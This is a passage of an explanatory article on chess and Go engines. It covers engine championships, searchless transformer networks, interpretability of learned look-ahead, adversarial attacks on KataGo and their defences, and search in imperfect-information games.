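| 14 | February 2019 | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 7, 79, 14 | 46.5–53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 12, 71, 17 | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 23, 61, 16 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | October 2020 | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | 14, 78, 8 | 53–47 |
| 21 | August 2021 | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 |
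| 23 | November 2022 | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | April 2023 | 20, 64, 16 | 52–48 |
| 25 | October 2023 | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 |
| 26 | June 2024 | 31, 52, 17 | 57–43 |
| 27 | January 2025 | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 |

Leela won two of the 13 matches. The first three were so close that chance could explain who won, and the engines were probably about equally strong at the time. Stockfish regained the title in July 2020, still using a handcrafted evaluation function. It had NNUE by the next Superfinal and has not lost one since.

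The number of draws has fallen mostly because of the choice of openings. The organisers set the opening moves, and strong engines would draw nearly every game from a balanced start. Chessdom explains that decisive games require risky openings. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so White can win both games from a lopsided opening and leave the engines level.

Leela still won another event in 2024, finishing a point ahead of Stockfish 17, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. But it missed the season 29 Superfinal in early 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the leading scores in the top division as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Leela. Reckless, a newcomer by Arseniy Surkov, combines alpha-beta search with a small network, as Stockfish does. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in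 the final.

Leela has moved away from AlphaZero's method. In 2022 its developers replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, the kind of network used in today's language models. By late 2024 most of its networks learned from data produced by earlier self-play runs, rather than from new games generated during training.

### The "bitter lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards, such as the results of games), argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He wrote that this helps for a while, but general methods that can take advantage of growing computing power eventually win by a wide margin. He singled out search and learning as two such methods, and chess and Go were among his main examples.

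The evaluation function of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, is now close to what Sutton recommended. The neural network version, NNUE, overtook the handmade one almost at once, and the developers deleted the last of the handmade code in July 2023. Stockfish's latest network learned from Leela's scores, so its knowledge comes largely from self-play.

Stockfish's search is a harder case. Alpha-beta search is a general method that works for any two-player, zero-sum game with perfect information, and Sutton counted Deep Blue's massive search as a victory for general methods. But people devised Stockfish's many rules for ordering and pruning moves, often with chess in mind. AlphaZero did without such rules, and in 2017 Silver and colleagues found that it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Its descendants nevertheless fell behind as computers got faster, whereas on a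 simple reading of Sutton's lesson they should have pulled further ahead.

Computing power played a large part in Stockfish's progress. People usually propose the changes, and volunteers' machines have played more than ten billion games to test them. The developers keep a change only if the results support it. Sutton could reasonably claim this as a kind of learning, although it is limited to one game and depends on a steady supply of human suggestions.

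Sutton's claim is also about the long run, while a TCEC match compares engines on the hardware available at the time. A larger network on much faster chips might yet beat Stockfish without any chess-specific search rules. For now, though, the best engine still needs search rules written by people, although it no longer needs handwritten rules for evaluating positions.

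## How well the networks play without search

The strongest engines all search, so their results do not show how much of their strength comes from search and how much from the network. Researchers can separate the two by switching search off. The program then evaluates only the current position, or the positions one ply later, and plays the move with the best score.

### A network trained on Stockfish's scores

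In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's scores. They took 10 million games from Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to score each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

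The network receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. The program runs it once per legal move and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, getting every move of the solution right. Only 1.3% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorization explains little of this result.

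In blitz games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this gap of nearly 600 points arises because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, the two pools of players rarely mix, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the same network against Stockfish and reports a rating of 2505 for it and 2584 for a version half the size.

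Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. This caution seems right, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in long games.

Some of the network's errors come from its design. It receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time. It also puts every nearly certain win in the same top range, so it may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. To work around the first problem, the researchers scored a drawing repetition as 50%. For the second, when the five best moves all scored above 99%, they used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. The network therefore had a little help from search when it earned its online ratings.

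A smaller version of the network, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Much of its skill evidently depended on familiar kinds of position.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. In the middle column, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation.

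| Program | Policy alone | Value after each move | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

A search of 400 simulations added 440 points to the rating of Leela's better searchless version, which gives the version with search an expected score of 93% against the one without. AlphaZero gained 478 points from search. Stockfish was rated 2711 when given a twentieth of a second per legal move, the same time it had for scoring the training data. The network trained on those scores was rated 412 points lower.

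### Better networks

Leela's current networks use a design that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) adapted to the board. Ruoss and colleagues' network takes the position as a string of 77 characters, in which neighbouring squares on the same column are eight characters apart. Chessformer has one *token*, or unit of input, for each of the 64 squares.

In each layer of a transformer, *attention* lets every token gather information from the others in proportions that the network computes from their contents. Chessformer adds a correction to these proportions, computed from the whole board, so that squares can count as close when a piece could move between them. In one example with a white rook on c1, the correction gives more weight to squares a rook's move away, and the ordinary part of attention gives more weight to important pieces. Together they give a high weight to a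 pinned black knight on c5. In small test networks with about 4 million weights, the correction added 83 Elo points compared with simply labelling each square.

The full network has 191 million weights and learned from a fixed set of Leela's self-play games. Monroe and colleagues compared it with one of Leela's older convolutional networks and with the network from Ruoss and colleagues, fixing the latter network's rating at 2299.

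| Network | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer | Value after each move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Value after each move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Convolutional | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Convolutional | Value after each move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

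Using its policy alone, Chessformer outplayed the network from Ruoss and colleagues with less than a fiftieth of the computation. When Leela searched, replacing its convolutional network with Chessformer added 112, 111 and 105 Elo points at three time limits, each twice as long as the one before. Within that range, extra search time did little to make up for a weaker network.

Leela's networks, like AlphaZero's, learn to imitate a search, using positions from games played with search. Miłosz and colleagues argued that neither the search's choices nor these positions suit a network that will play without search. They further trained BT4, a released Chessformer network, on games it played against itself without search. A penalty discouraged it from giving up moves that the original network had rated as promising.

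After 2,000 training steps, one version solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and gained about 12 Elo points (±8). The strongest version gained 17 points, but that figure is exaggerated because it is the best of several.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions. The retrained network solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, none of which it had seen, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. A high puzzle score is therefore weak evidence that a network plays whole games well.

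The further training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose a wrong move, its second choice was correct. The new versions solved none of the 390 positions where the original had given the solution a probability below 5%.

Without search, the original network solved 99.9% of forced mates in one, 92.6% in three and 58.0% in five. A mate in five takes nine plies, and an engine that searches every line to that depth always finds it.

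### Paying for the search in advance

*Amortisation* means doing computation once, during training, to avoid repeating it at every move. The network from Ruoss and colleagues took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to score all the legal moves. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the training data. Even then, the network would be the weaker player, and this estimate ignores its training time and the difference in hardware.

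*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

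Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it therefore added about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

Jones then varied the size of the search during play on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training computation, a program could reach the same strength using about one fifteenth of the search computation. A program that spends 225 units of computation on each move would therefore need only about 15 with ten times the training, and about 1 with a hundred times. The search cannot shrink any further once the program evaluates just one position per move.

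Training usually takes far more computation than searching for one move, so the rate favours training less than it seems to. If training takes *T* units of computation and searching for one move takes *s*, ten times the training adds 9*T* and saves 14*s*/15 per move. The savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 × *T*/*s* moves. If the original training took as much computation as searching for a million moves, the program must play about 9.6 million moves to reach that point. Jones explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

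If training could replace search at the same rate in chess as in Hex, Leela would need about 160 times as much training to match its 400-simulation search with a single evaluation. Nobody has shown that the rate holds for chess, where programs are much further from perfect play than they are on a small Hex board.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns when they applied AlphaZero's method to Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters. They measured each player's strength as a number γ, defined so that a player's chance of beating an opponent is its own γ divided by the sum of the two players' γ values. An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in computation means that γ grows as computation to the power 500/400 = 1.25.

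In both of Neumann and Gros's games, γ followed a power law in network size and another in training compute, with nearly the same exponents in each game. The best network size for a given compute budget also grew as a power of the budget. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such a law lets researchers choose the network size before training.

Later work on chess found diminishing returns from search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program with a rating of 1,658 when it used only its policy and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, less than half the average gain per tenfold increase. A much smaller network, trained to copy the full one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches. The full network was about 240 points stronger than this with only 10,000 searches, so a large search did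 not make up for the smaller network.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding tree search also strengthened programs whose networks had been trained without it, and that they kept improving with more simulations.

### Signs of look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might rely only on patterns in the current position, or it might do some look-ahead within its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such look-ahead in an earlier Leela transformer, using 22,500 puzzles selected because this network solved them and a weaker one did not.

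In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its calculations for the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*.

1. Run the network on the puzzle. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each square in each layer.
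2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that alters Leela's choice of move but has little effect on the weaker network. Run Leela on the changed position and store the activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the stored ones.
4. Measure how much the probability of the winning move falls.

The square where the third ply lands, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, the largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

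They also found a part of the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third ply's square back to the first ply's. The strength of this link is a single number, one of about 1.5 million like it in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 18%.

A *probe*, a small model trained to predict one fact from a network's activations, predicted the third ply's square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%, so the probe alone does not account for the 92%.

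The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network uses the information and does not merely contain it. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved and followed only one line in each, so they showed that it looks ahead in those positions but did not show that it searches by comparing several lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one line, although its behaviour varied greatly between positions.

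A network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles where the middle layers favour the winning move but later layers replace it with a safer one. Miłosz and colleagues report that an intervention against this tendency restored most of the lost wins, which fits their finding that the correct move was usually the network's second choice.

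In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation in BT4, the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further. They approximated each layer with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". They then changed individual features to see which affected a move's probability.

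Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When they falsely activated the feature for a defending rook on h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%. When they removed a white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, it rose to 91.7%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solved 99.9% of mates in one, but even a one-ply search that recognises checkmate would have avoided this one.

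Jenner and colleagues traced a single line of play, whereas Lin and colleagues also compared the network's top two moves. They listed the 100 most influential features for each move and found that the two lists shared, on average, only 7% of their combined features. They interpret this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The small overlap is weaker evidence of an internal search than it may seem, because the network calculates each move's score from its start and end squares. Moves between different squares would use partly different features even if the network never compared their consequences.

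### Human and new concepts in AlphaZero

Networks can also contain knowledge that people recognise. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict human chess concepts, such as material and king safety, from AlphaZero's activations. Many of the probes were accurate, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of the concepts emerged during training at about the same time as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. The probes show that the activations contained this information, but not that AlphaZero used it to choose moves.

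In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns associated with its choice of plan in complex positions. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Because the concepts had no names, they represented each one with a set of puzzles.

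Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The group was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The solutions also included parts of AlphaZero's search tree, so the grandmasters may have learned from its search as well as from its network.

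## Weaknesses left by self-play training

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learned from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs.

The Elo formula would put this attacker about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single scale of strength can rank all of them. A high rating reflects how well a program does against its usual opponents, and someone looking for its mistakes may do much better against it.

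### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker used tree search, but at KataGo's turns the search took its moves from KataGo's own network. The attacker could therefore learn what KataGo would play, even when a good player would play something else. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

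Their first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A handwritten rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this one found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. The table shows the new attacker's results against the unpatched version.

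| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### The encircled group

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points.

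The attack goes roughly as follows.

1. The attacker builds a small living group in an area that KataGo mostly controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In six example games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo played without search and lost by between 106 and 138 points.

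Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, and a professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recounts Wu's suggestion that KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups with branches but fails for groups that form a loop. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so information travelling around the loop could return to its starting point, and the network might count the same liberties twice.

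### Why self-play missed it

Self-play trains a network only on positions that its own players reach, and rings around living groups are rare in normal games. When one appears, both players rely on the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the player who could attack it doesn't. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the error. AlphaZero's exploration noise can occasionally produce an unusual move, but this attack needs a long series of them.

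In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on play that no opponent can exploit. But this requires them to keep finding and correcting every profitable deviation, and real training covers a tiny part of the game tree.

Search does not necessarily correct the mistake. If the attacker needs ten more moves to fill the ring's liberties, the capture is about 20 plies away, and the network may still evaluate the ring as safe at every leaf before that. Averaging does not remove an error that all the leaves share. The search also spends little time on the attacker's moves, because they are odd and the policy gives them low probabilities.

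### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions where the attack was under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

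In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images. This might avoid the problem if Wu's explanation was right, because a vision transformer does not rely on passing information between neighbouring points.

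| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
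| | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift attack*, which exploits another weakness, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one in return. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so the attacker gets an extra move and uses it to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input marking moves forbidden by this rule.

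Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers. But it did not learn a general rule about rings. Changing the ring's size, or the shape of the group inside it, caused new mistakes, even though people find all these versions about equally easy to handle.

In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A defence against a much larger collection of attacks might therefore work if researchers could generate the attacks with less computation.

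The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the cause. Even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it with 512 simulations. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network mixing convolution and transformer layers lost to that attacker less often, but this does not show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, although their experiments do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

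### The position in 2026

KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but does not mention rings. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker, so it is unclear whether they have fixed the weakness.

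Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. Ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remarks without naming a program version or any particular games. His description fits the strategy that Pelrine used, but it is not evidence about the newest networks.

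In ordinary play, KataGo is still well ahead of humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, not by exploiting a known blind spot. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had done so years earlier. 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) more carefully described Shin's first win as the first by a professional in an official game, and noted the handicap.

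### Do rare failures matter?

These failures are rare in normal games. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. It hardly matters to someone analysing ordinary games, but its rarity there is a poor guide to games against an opponent who is trying to reach the bad positions. A player who knows the strategy can set up a ring in game after game.

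More search helps. Against the original KataGo, the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as the number of simulations rose about 2,400-fold. The last part of that drop, from 82% to 72%, could be chance, since each of those two figures comes from only 50 games. Even with ten million simulations per move, which took over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of the games.

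Search seems to help more when the network has also trained on some attacks. One attacker's win rate against the nine-round version fell from 81% to 4% with eight times as much search. Other attackers still won about half their games against defended networks at 65,536 simulations, so training and search together make attacks harder but don't prevent them.

### Fortresses and puzzles in chess

Chess engines can also misjudge a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break down, even with many more pieces. An engine may report a winning advantage because the material is uneven. To recognize the draw, it would have to establish that every plan fails, and the fifty-move rule may not end the game until 100 plies later. A person can often see at a glance that the attacking pieces have no way in.

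*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on two small collections of puzzles chosen to be hard for engines. The Challenge set has about 15 puzzles that each require several correct moves. The Penrose set has 53 positions, including fortresses and two positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. In one of these two, White can draw by moving the king to light squares, and any other move loses. AlphaZero's network predicted a White win, its search predicted a loss, and its policy did not favour the right moves.

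The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. They used a quickly trained version of AlphaZero, weaker than the original, and gave it a million simulations per position.

| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 76% | 96% |
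| The same, with extra exploration | 94% | 100% |

This is good evidence that the main problem was the choice of training positions, since the same network design and search could learn nearly all the solutions. As with the Go defences, the training did not generalise far. After training on a random selection of positions from the Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88% of those held back. When it trained on one of the two Penrose positions and faced the other, it solved only 12%.

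Leela has similar trouble. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which Leela's best network failed to solve some fortresses after a million simulations, often because it had barely explored the right move. More exploration improved the results. Another approach is to write code that detects fortresses, as in Crystal, a version of Stockfish.

### A team of different players

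Zahavy and colleagues also tried to make self-play more varied. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, with an extra input to identify the player. One player tried only to win. The others also earned a reward for placing their pieces, on average, on different squares from their most similar teammate. The reward shrank to zero once the players were different enough, so that they would not play badly just to be unusual.

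Each player ran its own search on a puzzle, and a rule chose among their answers, mainly by comparing the values they found. With the quickly trained version, a smaller team of five solved 11% more of a set of 200 hard puzzles than its main player did alone. With the full version and 100 million simulations, the gain was 9%. On the other four puzzle sets, the full team's gains were below 2%, and on the Penrose set it did slightly worse than its main player, though within the margin of error. Often, a player in the team found the right answer but the rule did not choose it.

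A team also gets more attempts than a single player, so the researchers gave the main player several searches with different random choices. The varied team still solved more puzzles.

In matches from 74 deliberately uneven openings, the team scored 57% against ordinary AlphaZero, a lead of 50 Elo points. Its main player alone led by 30 points. The extra 20 came from using hundreds of earlier games from each opening to choose the best player for it, so they would be harder to get in an unfamiliar position. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a team would resist a trained attacker.

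### Could the same attack work in chess or shogi?

People have beaten chess and shogi programs by exploiting specific flaws. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it took too many risks trying to win. The shogi program AWAKE lost to a trap in 2015. Both programs predate today's networks. There appears to be no published case of an otherwise weak opponent reliably beating a current top engine in either game, and Wang and colleagues left other games for future work.

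Chess engines may be harder to attack than Go programs. A serious mistake in chess usually loses material or allows checkmate within a few moves, so search is more likely to find it than to find the slow capture of a ring in Go. Stockfish also skips few moves entirely, and even in 2020 it could search about five times as many positions in a second as KataGo did for a whole move at its largest setting. Draws offer some protection too, because an engine that misjudges a fortress usually draws a game it expected to win, whereas an attacker in Go can win the game by exploiting one misjudged group.

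Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess is mostly *transitive*, meaning that if *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, then *A* usually beats *C*. They think this may be why more elaborate ways of choosing training opponents did not help their team. Apparent transitivity is weak evidence that chess engines are safe, because strong Go programs also seemed transitive until researchers trained an attacker against them.

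Attacks on the king can end the game quickly in shogi, as in chess, and drops probably make a permanent fortress harder to maintain. Programs that use MCTS, such as dlshogi and Leela, may be more vulnerable than those that use alpha-beta search, because a low policy probability can cause the search to overlook the winning reply. Training an attacker against each kind of engine would test this.

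## Why hidden information breaks this kind of search

The methods described so far rely on both players seeing the whole position. A version of rock-paper-scissors from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows what goes wrong when they can't. In this version, any result involving scissors counts double. The table gives the first player's score.

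| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If the second player sees the first move before replying, this is a perfect-information game of two plies. Rock loses 1 point to paper, paper loses 2 to scissors, and scissors loses 2 to rock. Minimax picks rock and loses 1.

Now suppose the first player writes the move down and the second has to reply without seeing it. Any predictable move still loses, so the first player should choose at random, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The average score is then

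- *p* − 2*s* against rock
- 2*s* − *r* against paper
- 2*r* − 2*p* against scissors

The rules treat both players alike, so neither can guarantee an average above 0. To guarantee 0, the first player must keep all three scores from going negative, so *p* must be at least 2*s*, 2*s* at least *r*, and *r* at least *p*. This is possible only if *r* = *p* = 2*s*. The probabilities add up to 1, so 5*s* = 1, and the best mix is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

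If the second player uses this mix too, rock scores −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, paper scores 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and scissors scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. A one-ply search with a perfect evaluation function would therefore value all three moves at 0, and the 40/40/20 mix can't be worked out from those values. In chess, exact values one ply ahead are enough, because any move with the highest value is a best move. Here, a player who relied on them might play rock every time and lose a point per game to an opponent who noticed and switched to paper. Brown, Sandholm and Amos attribute the problem to the assumption that the opponent's strategy is fixed, since rock is worth 0 only while the opponent keeps to the mix.

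### Equilibrium and exploitability

An *information set* is a group of game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. In the hidden version of the game, the second player has one information set with three states, one for each move the first player may have made, and must use the same strategy in all three. In chess, every information set contains a single state.

A *mixed strategy* gives each move a probability at every information set. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can raise their average score by changing strategy alone. A strategy's *exploitability* is the average amount a perfectly prepared opponent would win against it, counting both seats equally. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 1/3, because an opponent who always plays rock wins that much per game on average.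 The 40/40/20 mix has an exploitability of 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average, as Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. Such a player may not win much either. Against someone who always plays rock, the 40/40/20 mix only breaks even, while paper wins a point every time. But if the player switches to paper, an opponent can exploit that by playing scissors.

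Chess has equilibria too, but they don't require randomness. A perfect chess player could publish their reply to every position without giving opponents an advantage, while a perfect poker player could safely publish the probabilities of their actions, but not their cards or the results of their random choices.

### Guessing the hidden cards

An obvious way to reuse ordinary search is to guess the unseen cards. The program deals them at random many times, consistent with what it knows, solves each deal as if everyone could see all the cards, and plays the move with the best average result. In *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a paper on bridge first circulated in 1996 and published in 1998, Frank and Basin showed that this method makes two kinds of error that more samples don't fix.

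The first problem is *strategy fusion*. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a player can either take a certain win or guess which side is up, winning only if the guess is right. The program solves the two cases separately and finds that guessing heads wins if the coin is heads, and guessing tails wins if it is tails. It therefore rates guessing as highly as the certain win and may choose to guess. The error is that it used a different strategy in each case, although the player cannot tell the cases apart.

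*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) gives an example in which the sampling program loses points unnecessarily. The first player can give up 0.6 points to leave, or play rock-paper-scissors with a hidden move, which is worth 0. In each case it samples, the program lets the second player see the move, so playing appears to lose a full point, and the program gives up 0.6 points to avoid a fair game. Arjonilla and colleagues reduce the problem by searching a few plies with proper information sets before revealing everything. They prove that searching further this way never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that searching to the end of the game removes it.

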